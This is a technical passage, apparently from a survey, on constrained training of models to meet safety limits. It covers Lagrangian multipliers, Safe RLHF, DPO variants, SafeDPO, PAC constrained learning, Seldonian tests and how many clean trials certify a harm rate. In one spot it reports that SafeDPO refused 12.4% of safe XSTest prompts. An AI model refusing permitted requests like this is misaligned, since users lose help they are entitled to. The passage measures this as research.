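Resetting the multiplier to zero as soon as the constraint holds avoids overshoot in principle, but Sohrabi and colleagues point out that noisy estimates can trigger the reset by mistake. Suppose a model's true harm rate is 0.002, twice the limit of 0.001, and each minibatch contains 100 dangerous requests. About 82% of minibatches will contain no harmful answers, so the rule would keep resetting a multiplier that should be rising. Ordinary ascent is less sensitive to this noise because its update is proportional to the measured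 excess, so the errors average out over many minibatches unless the multiplier is at or near zero.

All these convergence results are local, meaning they hold once training is close enough to a solution. The function v(θ) from the previous section has a dip near θ = 0.96, where the violation is 0.594. A run that falls into this dip stays there while the multiplier rises each round, until the weight is so large that the gradient steps become unstable. Ramirez and colleagues suggest interpreting an ever-growing multiplier as a sign that the constraint cannot be satisfied. That would be wrong here, since θ = −1 satisfies it.

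### Averages over a run

Lagrangian methods have a guarantee that survives oscillation, but it concerns the average over the run. Each update raises the multiplier by at least η times the current excess, and clipping at zero can only add to that. Summing over T rounds gives

average excess ≤ (μ_T − μ_0) / (ηT)

If the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess over the run falls to zero or below, even if individual models keep violating the constraint. In the run on θ ≤ 1, the multiplier was 1.80 after 20 rounds, so the average excess was 0.09.

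For convex problems, a developer can turn this into a single model by averaging the parameters, since a convex function's value at the average of several points is never larger than the average of its values at those points. Without convexity, the averaged model can violate the constraint. In the cosine example, averaging the two ends of the interval gives π/4, where sin x is 0.707, above the limit of 0.5.

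The theorems for non-convex problems instead apply to picking one of the saved models at random for each prediction. If the models at the two ends of the interval each answer half the time, sin x and the task loss both average exactly 0.5. That loss equals the dual value and is lower than the 0.866 of the best single feasible model, but half the answers come from a model that breaks the limit by a wide margin. An equal mixture of models with harm rates of 0 and 0.002 meets a limit of 0.001 if the company's requirement concerns the overall harm rate, but fails if every deployed model must comply.

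Elenter and colleagues call randomisation impractical for modern networks because the developer has to store a growing collection of models, and say it also makes decisions harder to explain. In their COMPAS experiment, the last iterate performed about as well as the random mixture in both accuracy and constraint satisfaction. This supports the common practice of deploying the last iterate, but the frequent violations in the same experiment are a good reason to measure its constraint satisfaction before deployment.

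The distinction matters more in reinforcement learning, where training may involve real actions. A robot training in a real building cannot undo one episode's collisions by being careful in the next. Yet theorems about constrained reinforcement learning often bound the total excess over all episodes, which lets slack in one episode offset excess in another. Suppose a robot is allowed at most 25 units of damage per episode and alternates between 10 and 40. The total excess is zero, but every second episode exceeds the limit by 15. Counting only the positive excesses gives an average of 7.5 per episode, however long training lasts.

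### How much computation a guarantee takes

Training on a Lagrangian is a min–max problem, since it minimises over the parameters and maximises over the multipliers. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2021) that finding even an approximate local solution to a general min–max problem can take a number of gradient evaluations that grows exponentially in the number of variables, the required accuracy, or the steepness and curvature of the function. Elenter and colleagues cite this result as evidence that recovering feasible parameters is hard. However, the theorem concerns functions that are irregular in the maximising variables as well, whereas a Lagrangian is linear in its multipliers, so it doesn't show that constrained training is hard. A simpler reason for pessimism about the worst case is that non-convex constraints can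 encode logical puzzles for which nobody knows a fast method, and finding any feasible point then means solving the puzzle.

Positive results need assumptions that exclude such cases. They usually guarantee an approximate KKT point, where the expected length of the Lagrangian's gradient and the expected violation are both at most ε. *A Fletcher's Augmented Lagrangian-Based Stochastic First-Order Method for Nonconvex Equality-Constrained Optimization* (Cui, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rates for problems where both the task loss and the constraints must be estimated from samples. Early methods needed a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁶, and later penalty and augmented Lagrangian methods reduced this to 1/ε⁵. The paper's own algorithm needs 1/ε³. Ignoring constants, an accuracy of 0.01 takes a trillion samples at the 1/ε⁶ rate, ten billion at 1/ε⁵ and a million at 1/ε³. The newest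 rate has the same dependence on ε as the best methods for unconstrained training with smooth minibatch gradients.

*Stochastic Smoothed Primal-Dual Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2025) points out that the augmented Lagrangian analyses behind the 1/ε⁵ rate rely on large penalty weights to show that the constraints hold, and that the multiplier updates contribute nothing to that argument. In effect, these analyses treat the algorithms as penalty methods. Liu and Xu (2025), in *A SPIDER-type stochastic subgradient method for expectation-constrained nonconvex nonsmooth optimization*, explicitly use an exact penalty for constraints on averages, such as fairness requirements, and allow nonsmooth losses. According to Cui and colleagues, the method needs about 1/ε⁴ gradient samples and 1/ε⁶ samples of the constraint values, and it assumes a uniform version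 of Slater's condition.

Cui and colleagues assume that feasible parameters exist, but a developer who sets an ambitious safety limit may not know whether they do. They also assume that the constraint gradients stay linearly independent by a fixed margin throughout training. For a single constraint, this means that the slope of the constrained quantity must stay away from zero. The theorem on dynamic barrier descent has the same condition, and the dip in v(θ) breaks it here too. When the condition holds, some direction always reduces the violation until it reaches zero. The theorem therefore assumes that there are no points where training could get stuck while still violating a constraint, although such points are what make feasibility hard to guarantee.

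The algorithm handles only equality constraints, and its step sizes depend on that margin and on several smoothness constants, all unknown for a large network. For problems with inequality constraints, such as a limit on the harm rate, the review lists a method by Shi and Wang that needs 1/ε³ gradient samples but 1/ε⁵ samples of the constraint values. The guarantee for Cui and colleagues' algorithm, like Ghadimi and Lan's for SGD, holds on average for a randomly chosen iterate, so a single run can end with a model that violates the constraints by several times ε.

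## Constrained training of language models

A Lagrangian method has to optimise the Lagrangian at every multiplier it tries, and for most neural networks the optimum has no known formula. Language models are a partial exception because fine-tuning normally includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and with this penalty the best distribution of answers has an exact formula. Several safety methods use this formula. Most of their guarantees hold for an ideal model that can assign any probability to any answer, and apply to trained weights only under further assumptions.

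### The problem and its solution

Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, and let π_ref be the reference model from which fine-tuning starts. A reward r scores how helpful an answer is and a cost c scores how harmful it is. The usual problem is to

maximise E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[c] ≤ d

where the averages run over prompts and the model's own answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets how much reward a given amount of drift must earn.

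With a multiplier λ, the Lagrangian is E[r − λ(c − d)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref). For a single prompt, define

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r − λc = β ln(π_λ/π_ref) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the Lagrangian turns it into

β ln Z + λd − β · KL(π‖π_λ)

Only the last term depends on π. A divergence is never negative, so the Lagrangian has a unique maximum at π = π_λ, unlike in the earlier example with task loss −θ, where the optimal multiplier left every θ equally good. If some distribution satisfies the constraint with slack, π_λ at the optimal multiplier is the constrained optimum.

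The problem is convex over distributions because average reward and average cost are linear in the probabilities, and the KL divergence is convex in them. As with other networks, the problem isn't convex over the weights. Suppose a network with two weights, a and b, gives a harmful answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ab)). This probability is about 0.05 at (3, −1) and at (−1, 3), but 0.73 at their midpoint (1, 1), so two settings that satisfy the constraint can have an average that violates it.

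### An example with three answers

Suppose the reference model gives three answers with equal probability and β = 1. The first answer is harmful, with reward 2 and cost 1. The second is harmless, with reward 1 and cost 0. The third is a refusal, with reward 0 and cost 0. By the formula, the odds of the harmful answer against the other two are e^(2−λ)/(e + 1). Limiting its probability to 0.2 limits these odds to 0.25, so at the limit e^(2−λ) ≈ 0.93 and λ ≈ 2.07.

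| | Reference model | No constraint, λ = 0 | Limit 0.2, λ ≈ 2.07 | Limit 0.001, λ ≈ 7.59 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answer | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.200 | 0.001 |
| Harmless answer | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.585 | 0.730 |
| Refusal | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.215 | 0.269 |
| Average reward | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Training for reward alone doubles the probability of the harmful answer. The constraint shifts probability from that answer to the other two without changing the ratio of their probabilities. No finite λ reduces the harmful answer's probability to exactly zero.

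A fixed penalty weight of 2.07 would solve this problem as well as any adaptive method. The remaining work is to find that weight and then train a network whose answers follow the formula.

### Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) is a constrained version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The developer fits a reward model to the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model to the harm comparisons, assuming that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores (the Bradley–Terry model). A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the language model on r − λc with the drift penalty, while λ rises or falls with the average cost.

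Safe RLHF uses descent and ascent on a Lagrangian, so it can oscillate. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) note in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* that it comes with no guarantee about the model it produces. They also report that Beaver-v3, a released model trained this way, had a limit of −3 on its average cost. Positive costs mean unsafe answers, so the developers had built in a margin.

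In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) retrained a 7-billion-parameter model with Safe RLHF and had five people judge two answers to each of 100 test questions. The share of safe answers rose from 43% before safety training to 93.2%, while the share of helpful answers fell from 86.8% to 49.7%. Some of that fall is intended, because many of the questions ask for something harmful. After training, 6.8% of answers were unsafe, which is far above a limit such as 1 in 1,000, but Safe RLHF constrains an average score and was not given a limit on the rate of unsafe answers.

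### Calculating the multiplier before training

Putting π_λ back into the Lagrangian gives the dual function

D(λ) = β · E[ln E_ref[exp((r − λc)/β)]] + λd

The inner average is taken over answers from the reference model, so a developer can evaluate D(λ) for any λ without training anything. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) use this property in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. They sample answers from the reference model, score each for helpfulness and safety, and find the λ that minimises D. Then they train the language model once, with that λ as a fixed weight.

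One version of the method, MoCAN, does this training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the model. If π is the best model for some reward, that reward equals β ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The difference in reward between two answers can therefore be calculated from the probabilities that π and π_ref assign to them. DPO adjusts the model until these differences predict which answer in each pair is preferred. For MoCAN, software generates the preferences from the helpfulness score plus λ times the safety score.

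Huang and colleagues required the average safety score to exceed the reference model's by a set margin, and tested eight margins from −1.4 to 5.4. They calculated the multipliers from 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with each multiplier. The calculation predicted the measured improvements well, and the models nearly satisfied the constraints.

The number of answers per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. With fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, the calculated multiplier was too large, especially for strict margins. A likely reason is that small samples miss rare safe answers. If the reference model answers a prompt safely only 1% of the time, the probability that 128 samples contain no safe answer is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. The calculation then underestimates how safe the model can become and produces a larger multiplier.

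Huang and colleagues also prove that errors in the scores worsen the result at most in proportion to their size. If the learned safety model misjudges the difference between two reference answers by a root mean square error of ε, the constraint violation is at most a constant times ε. The theorem assumes that the true optimum also satisfies the constraint under the learned scores, an assumption Du and colleagues consider hard to verify. The theorem applies to the ideal distribution π_λ, so only the experiments provide evidence about trained weights.

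A model that satisfies a margin can still be unsafe in absolute terms. Kim and colleagues retrained MoCAN with multipliers from 0.1 to 2, and a separate cost model rated 40 to 50% of the answers safe. A second version by Huang's team replaces the score models with language models trained on one preference each, and it reached 90.6% with a multiplier of 3.2. These figures are compatible with the original results, because an average score can improve by the required margin while half the answers remain unsafe.

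### From the ideal distribution to trained weights

A multiplier that is right for the ideal distribution may be wrong for a network that can only approximate it. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents an algorithm that repeatedly trains the model at the current multiplier, measures the constraint on the trained model's answers and updates the multiplier. The paper reports significantly better constraint satisfaction on two preference data sets.

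Their bound on the duality gap has nearly the same form as the one from Elenter and colleagues, but ν now measures how closely the network can match any distribution of answers. The match must hold on each prompt, both in total probability difference and in divergence from the reference model. If some weights also satisfy each constraint with slack greater than Mν, the gap is at most

(M + β + M‖λ‖₁) · ν

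where M bounds the size of the reward and of the amount by which an answer's score differs from the limit, and λ is the optimal multiplier when each limit is stricter by Mν. In the three-answer example M = 2, so ν = 0.01 gives a duality gap of at most about 0.07.

The multiplier is less certain because its error can grow with the square root of ν. Zhang and colleagues bound this error using the curvature of D at its minimum, which in the example is the variance of the cost, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. By this bound, the multiplier could be off by up to about 0.9 when ν = 0.01. If it were 0.9 too low, the formula would give the harmful answer a probability of about 0.38, nearly twice the limit.

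Real networks probably do not have a small ν in the sense the theorem requires. A network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 112 billion bits. The assumption covers every conceivable rule about which prompts to refuse, and with more than 112 billion possible prompts, there are more such rules than settings of the weights. So for some rule, every setting gives the correct response a probability of at most one half on at least one prompt. That makes ν at least 1, and no weights can have slack greater than M.

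Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that very large networks can approximate any function and that aligned models stay close to their reference model. A weaker assumption would probably be enough, since the bounds compare the network only with the formula's solutions at particular multipliers. But nobody has measured how closely a trained model matches even these solutions.

The theory also assumes that training finds the best weights for each multiplier. The rewritten Lagrangian implies that, at the optimal multiplier, a model whose Lagrangian is g below the ideal maximum has an average divergence of g/β from the ideal distribution. If costs lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by divergence, then implies that the model's average cost exceeds the limit by at most √(g/(2β)). This holds for any network and any training method.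 With β = 0.1, a common choice in these experiments, the bound allows a violation of up to 0.22 for a shortfall of 0.01, and guaranteeing a violation below 0.001 requires a shortfall of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes leaving the weights unchanged and applying the formula during generation, using an approximate multiplier to reweight the candidates for each next piece of text. Developers can then change the limit without retraining. One of the paper's theorems bounds the shortfall in the Lagrangian when the exact multiplier is known, but it doesn't separately bound the constraint violation. The limit may also be loose. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 judged just over 90% of the answers above a proposed safety threshold to be harmless, so a model could meet the threshold even if nearly one in ten of its answers were harmful.

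### Primal-dual DPO

DPO cannot use the combined score r − λc directly, because people compare answers for helpfulness and for harm separately. Du and colleagues get around this by first training a model π_r on the helpfulness comparisons alone. Rearranging the formula then expresses the difference in cost between two answers, y and y′, through the probabilities of two language models:

c(y) − c(y′) = (β/λ) · [ln(π_r(y)/π(y)) − ln(π_r(y′)/π(y′))]

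In the three-answer example, π_r gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.665 and the harmless answer 0.245, and the constrained solution changes these to 0.2 and 0.585. The bracket is then about 2.07, and dividing it by λ gives 1, the correct difference in cost. Training adjusts π until the differences computed this way predict which answers people judged more harmful, so the method does not need a reward model or a cost model.

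After each round of training, people label samples of the new model's answers as safe or unsafe, and the algorithm updates λ from the estimated average cost. After K rounds it picks one of the K models at random. Du and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the loss of reward and the constraint violation shrink at a rate of 1/√K, apart from errors from estimating the cost and from gaps in the comparison data. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, a known upper bound on the multiplier, the existence of a policy that satisfies the constraint with slack, and exact minimisation in every round.

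The theorem applies to a model represented as a table with a separate entry for every pair of prompt and answer, and the paper leaves the extension to networks for future work. In such a table, comparisons of other answers provide no information about a new one, so each answer missing from the comparisons adds at least its probability times the largest possible cost to the violation bound. Language models mostly generate answers that no data set contains, so the bound allows almost any violation. A variant that collects new comparisons during training removes the dependence on the original data, but its bound becomes small only when the number of rounds exceeds the number of possible prompt–answer pairs.

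The implementation also departs from the theorem. One version keeps λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so it is a fixed-weight method. The other starts from the model with λ = 2 and adjusts λ for 20 training steps, using an existing cost model in place of human labels. Du and colleagues report that this version did much better than its starting point and came second to Beaver-v3 on the main test set.

Their detailed scores are hard to reconcile with that ranking. The adaptive version with its chosen limit of 1.495 has a harmlessness score (the average cost with its sign reversed) of −3.0 and a helpfulness score of −10.0. The version with λ fixed at 3 does better on both, with 10.6 and 0.1 from the same two scoring models. The scores may be on different scales, but as published they don't show that adapting the multiplier helped. The result is also sensitive to the limit, since lowering it from 1.495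 to 1.4 raised the harmlessness score by 5.5 points and cut the helpfulness score by 2.4.

### Ruling out unsafe answers

An average limit allows some harmful answers if others are safe enough. SafeDPO instead starts from the requirement that every unsafe answer has zero probability. If the reward of unsafe answers is set to minus infinity, the formula gives the reference model restricted to safe answers and reweighted by exp(r/β). In the three-answer example, the probabilities become 0, 0.731 and 0.269.

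Kim and colleagues prove that a finite penalty C on unsafe answers approaches this solution as C grows, if rewards are bounded and the reference model answers every prompt safely with probability at least δ. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most ε once

C ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β ln((1−δ)/δ) + β ln((1−ε)/ε)

For the example, with δ = 2/3 and ε = 0.001, this gives 8.2, slightly more than the 7.59 that the exact calculation requires.

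In practice, SafeDPO edits the helpfulness comparisons and then runs DPO, with no penalty or multiplier. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, it reverses the preference. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair. An optional margin Δ increases the gap the loss requires between safe and unsafe answers. The proofs show that training on the edited data has the same ideal solution as the original constrained problem, and that Δ doesn't change it.

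A trained network cannot reach that solution because it computes probabilities from finite scores, which give every answer a nonzero probability. For every value of Δ, the loss on a safe–unsafe pair keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches its lower limit. Δ can therefore change the outcome of a finite run, and helpfulness deteriorated at Δ = 50. The equivalence also holds for an average over all possible pairs of answers, but the training set had about 27,000 pairs. For answers outside that set, safety depends on how the network generalises.

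In theory, all of SafeDPO's answers should be safe. In the experiments, a cost model rated 97.2% of them safe on the main test set, and between 95.5% and 97.9% for models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Part of the shortfall may come from disagreement between the cost model and the training labels. Filtering out the pairs with an unsafe preferred answer, without swapping any, produced only 50.5% safe answers. Human evaluators judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, compared with 93.2% for Safe RLHF, a difference of about two answers in 200.

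A cost model closely resembling the one used in Safe RLHF's training gave Safe RLHF a higher average harmlessness score than SafeDPO (11.8 against 7.7), but it also classed more of Safe RLHF's answers as unsafe (8.75% against 4%). A model may therefore do well on the average that Safe RLHF constrains and still give more unsafe answers.

SafeDPO's stricter requirement led to more unnecessary refusals. On XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that often resemble unsafe ones, SafeDPO gave no harmful answers to the unsafe prompts but fully or partly refused 12.4% of the safe ones. Safe RLHF refused 3.2% of the safe prompts and gave harmless answers to 84.5% of the unsafe ones. XSTest has too few unsafe prompts to check a limit of 1 harmful answer in 1,000.

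## From the training data to new data of the same kind

Premise 3 is that a model that satisfies the constraint on its training examples also satisfies it on new examples from the same population. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that constrained methods can fail here, and add that penalties don't solve the problem either. Theory gives little assurance that the premise holds for large models. A developer can instead test the finished model on held-out data, and use a short calculation to find how low a harm rate the test can establish.

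### Fitting every safety example

A flexible enough model can memorise refusals to the dangerous requests in its training data and still answer every other dangerous request. Learning theorists measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of requests on which a class of models can produce every possible pattern of harmful and harmless answers.

A standard bound, which Chamon and colleagues use, says that with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class has a population harm rate within

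√( [1 + ln(4(2N)ᵈ/δ)] / N )

of its rate on N training requests, where d is the VC dimension. For d = 1 million, which is small for a network, and N = 10,000, the bound is about 31. A rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless here. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 32 trillion dangerous requests. Networks usually generalise far better than this worst-case bound suggests, but the bound cannot certify that a particular one has done so.

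A bound on the total loss is even less informative about safety. Suppose the penalty weight is 10, the combined loss is 2.00 on the training data, and a theorem guarantees that it is at most 2.01 on the population. If the task loss stays the same, the safety loss can rise by as much as 0.001, which would double it if it started at 0.001. It can rise further if the task loss is lower on the population than on the training data. Without further information, the only bound on the safety loss is the earlier one, the total divided by the penalty weight, which is about 0.2 here.

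Bounding the safety loss separately avoids this problem, but the bound then depends on the number of safety examples alone. If 1% of a million training examples are dangerous requests, the safety loss is computed on only 10,000 examples. For a fixed class of models, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of examples, so the bound for the safety loss is about ten times looser than the one for the task loss.

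### Probably approximately correct constrained learning

In ordinary learning theory, a class of models is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if some algorithm can get as close as desired to the lowest population loss in the class, with as high a probability as desired, given enough samples. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, extend this definition to problems with constraints. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, and for any data distributions, the algorithm must return a model that with probability at least 1 − δ is both

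- near-optimal: its population task loss is within ε of the best feasible value;
- near-feasible: each constrained quantity is at most ε above its level on the population.

*Everywhere Learning* (2026) uses the same definition, with separate samples for the task and the constraint. The tolerance ε matters more when the limit is low. If the permitted harm rate is 0.001, a model with ε = 0.001 could have a harm rate of 0.002. Chamon and colleagues also allow a fixed extra error in the task loss, because a network cannot represent every function, but this doesn't loosen the constraints.

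Their main theorem shows that, at the best multipliers, the Lagrangian computed from samples has a minimiser that exceeds each limit, measured on the population, by at most that constraint's generalisation error. For a class of fixed complexity, this error shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes about four times as many samples. Adding constraints loosens the bound only slightly. With an overall failure probability of 5%, going from one constraint to 20 raises the term ln(1/δ) in the bound from about 4.6 to 7.1.

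The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds this minimiser. It also implies that large networks, which make the duality gap smaller, need more data because they are more flexible. When data are scarce, Chamon and colleagues recommend simpler models and looser constraints. A developer whose safety limit is fixed can't loosen that constraint, so only the first option is available.

### A problem that samples almost always get wrong

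Minimising the average task loss on the samples, subject to the constraints on the samples, can fail even with a large amount of data. Chamon and colleagues give an example with only two candidates, θ = (1, 1) and θ = (1, 0). On the population, the constraints reduce to θ₁ ≥ 1 and θ₂ ≤ 1, and both candidates satisfy them. The task loss is 1/16 for (1, 1) and 1/8 for (1, 0), so (1, 1) is the correct solution.

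The data for the constraints contain a random number τ, uniform between −½ and ½. Its population mean is zero, but its sample mean τ̄ is almost surely not exactly zero. On the sample, the constraints become

θ₁ ≥ 1 + τ̄θ₂ and θ₂ ≤ 1 + τ̄θ₁

(1, 1) breaks the constraint on θ₁ if τ̄ is positive and the constraint on θ₂ if τ̄ is negative. The other candidate, (1, 0), satisfies both constraints in either case. The sampled problem therefore has the wrong solution with probability 1, however large the sample, and that solution's task loss is twice the optimum. Without the constraints, minimising the average loss over enough samples would pick (1, 1), so the class is learnable in the ordinary sense.

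This happens because (1, 1) lies exactly on both limits, so the slightest sampling error makes it look infeasible. Loosening each limit by 0.01 would admit (1, 1) in more than 99.9% of samples of size 10,000. But looser limits can also admit models that actually violate the constraints, and Chamon and colleagues note that the right amount of loosening is rarely known. Tightening the limits would exclude both candidates. Their theorem doesn't cover this example because it requires a candidate with slack in every constraint.

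In the counterexample, sampling error makes the result worse at the task but leaves it feasible. Sampling error can also hide a violation. For example, a model with a true harm rate of 0.0011 exceeds a limit of 0.001, but about 46% of the time it gives ten or fewer harmful answers on 10,000 random requests and so appears to comply.

### Separate data for the multipliers

In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) fit the parameters by gradient steps on one half of the data and adjust each multiplier according to the constraint violation on the other half. If a model has only memorised safe answers to its training requests, the violation on the other half stays high and the multiplier keeps rising.

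The simplest version of the method allows only a finite grid of multipliers. Each multiplier produces one model, which depends only on the first half of the data. The second half is used only to choose or mix these models. If there are 100 of them, it is unlikely that any looks much safer on 10,000 new requests than it really is, and the number of parameters in each model makes no difference. For one limit on a harm rate, with losses of at most 1, the bound on the gap between the second half and the population is

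√( [ln(10/ε) + ln(2/δ)] / (2N) )

where N is the number of examples in the second half and ε is the accuracy of the optimisation. With N = 10,000, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most about 0.025. That is still 25 times the company's limit of 0.001, and about 6.5 million requests would be needed to reduce it to 0.001. But the VC bound required trillions, even for a small network.

The proof assumes that training can nearly minimise the weighted loss for every multiplier. A second version of the method uses gradient descent and assumes strongly convex losses instead. Cotter and colleagues ran their experiments with simpler algorithms that have no guarantee. They compared using a separate half of the training data for each purpose with using all of it for both, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

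On the COMPAS reoffending data, a small network trained in the usual way satisfied the fairness constraints during training, but its worst violation on test data averaged 0.038. Splitting the training data into separate halves reduced this to 0.004 and raised the error rate from 35.3% to 37.8%. For a network predicting income from census data, the split reduced the violation from 0.011 to 0.005 and raised the error rate from 15.6% to 16.9%. It also helped a linear model that predicted local crime rates. It made almost no difference for matching business listings, where the violation was 0.073 without the split and 0.072 with it. Those models already violated the constraints during training, so poor generalisation wasn't the only problem.

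### A test that can reject the model

Data that set the multipliers influence the model, so they cannot also provide an independent final test. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), Thomas and colleagues proposed a framework that requires an algorithm to control its own probability of returning an unsafe model. They called it Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction, and published a later account in *Science* in 2019. A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

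1. The developer chooses a safety limit and a permitted failure probability δ, and splits the data into two parts.
2. Training uses the first part to produce a candidate model.
3. The algorithm uses the second part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's constrained quantity. The method for computing the bound must give a value below the truth with probability at most δ.
4. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

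The algorithm returns an unsafe model only if the true value is above the limit but the computed bound is within it. In that case, the bound is below the true value, which happens with probability at most δ. This proof works for any model and any training method, so a test on new data can replace the first three premises.

The guarantee applies to all runs of the algorithm, including those that return no model. If δ = 0.1 and every candidate is unsafe, the algorithm returns a model in at most 10% of runs, but every model it returns is unsafe. A model that passes therefore does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being safe.

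A Seldonian test also doesn't repair a model that fails it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) proposes making an existing model usable by rejecting some of its outputs instead. This method controls the expected risk, whereas a Seldonian test gives a more conservative guarantee that holds with high probability.

### High-confidence RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a Seldonian test to Safe RLHF. During training, the algorithm adds a safety margin to the measured average cost, because a candidate model optimised against the training data tends to look safer on that data than it is.

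The final test uses answers to m held-out prompts. If their average cost is c̄ and the standard deviation is s, the upper bound is

c̄ + t · s/√m

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ. The researchers used δ = 0.1 and m = 4,000, for which t is about 1.28. If the standard deviation were 5, the average cost would have to be at most −0.10 to pass a limit of zero. The bound assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation with thousands of prompts. For bounded costs, Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption.

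In one experiment, the team ran the procedure 30 times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each time on 1,000 training examples resampled from a larger set. All 30 candidates passed the test and satisfied the limit on a large held-out data set, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject a bad candidate.

In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 72,000 examples and compared the new method with Safe RLHF at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12 on the average cost. The new method satisfied all five limits, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. They ran each limit only once, which they acknowledge is too few runs to estimate a failure rate.

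The extra caution didn't seem to make the model less helpful. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4o mini rated the new method's answer more helpful in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%.

Like Safe RLHF, the method limits the average score from a cost model, not the rate of harmful answers. Between 1% and 3% of the answers were still unsafe by the cost model's threshold. To certify that at most 1 in 1,000 answers is harmful, a developer has to count the harmful ones.

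### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Since 1 − p is at most e^(−p), this value is at most ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. A model with a higher harm rate would have had more than a 95% chance of failing at least once. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers of trials in the first three rows below.

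| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
| --- | --- |
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| about 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

High-confidence RLHF had no failures in 30 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 9.5% on the procedure's failure rate, just below the permitted 10%. This bound assumes the runs were independent, but they resampled the same data.

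A model's rate of harmful answers must be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A model with a rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of giving no harmful answers in 2,995 trials. A developer could plan to allow one harmful answer, but would then need about 4,740 trials to establish the same limit.

Many public test sets are too small to check a limit of 1 in 1,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that a model with exactly this harm rate would have a 59.4% chance of giving no harmful answers on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set. A clean result on AdvBench only shows that the rate is below 0.57%. A clean result on the largest set in the review, which has 2,100 prompts, can only show that the rate is below 0.14%.

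These figures assume that the trials are independent and come from the population of interest. Ten answers to each of 1,000 requests make 10,000 answers, but if the model responds to a given request the same way every time, there are only 1,000 independent trials and the bound is 0.3%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes a similar point about AI companies' published safety evaluations, some of which count repeated attempts at one task. It also warns that a reported rate of 0% may be rounded, and that nobody can tell how strong the evidence is without the number of trials.

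### Why the test data must stay unused

The 3/n bound requires the model to be fixed before the test requests are drawn. Training data violate this condition because training adjusts the parameters to give good results on those requests. An assistant that has memorised 10,000 refusals passes all 10,000 trials, even if it answers every other dangerous request. Applying the bound to its training data would put its harm rate below 0.03%, when the true rate could be close to 100%.

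Using the same test set to choose among models has a milder version of this effect. Suppose a developer tests 20 models on 2,995 requests and keeps any that passes. If each has a true harm rate of 0.001, each has a 5% chance of passing. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that developers may already have calibrated a system to pass such a test.

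If the developer fixes the list of K models in advance, they can correct the bounds by allowing each model an error probability of 0.05/K instead of 0.05. The bound for a model with no failures then becomes ln(20K)/n, which is about 6/n for 20 models and 9.9/n for 1,000. Certifying a rate of one in a million would take about 6 million clean trials with 20 models, or 10 million with 1,000, instead of 3 million. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), which studies AI agents that reuse their benchmarks, splits the permitted error between bounds in the same way.

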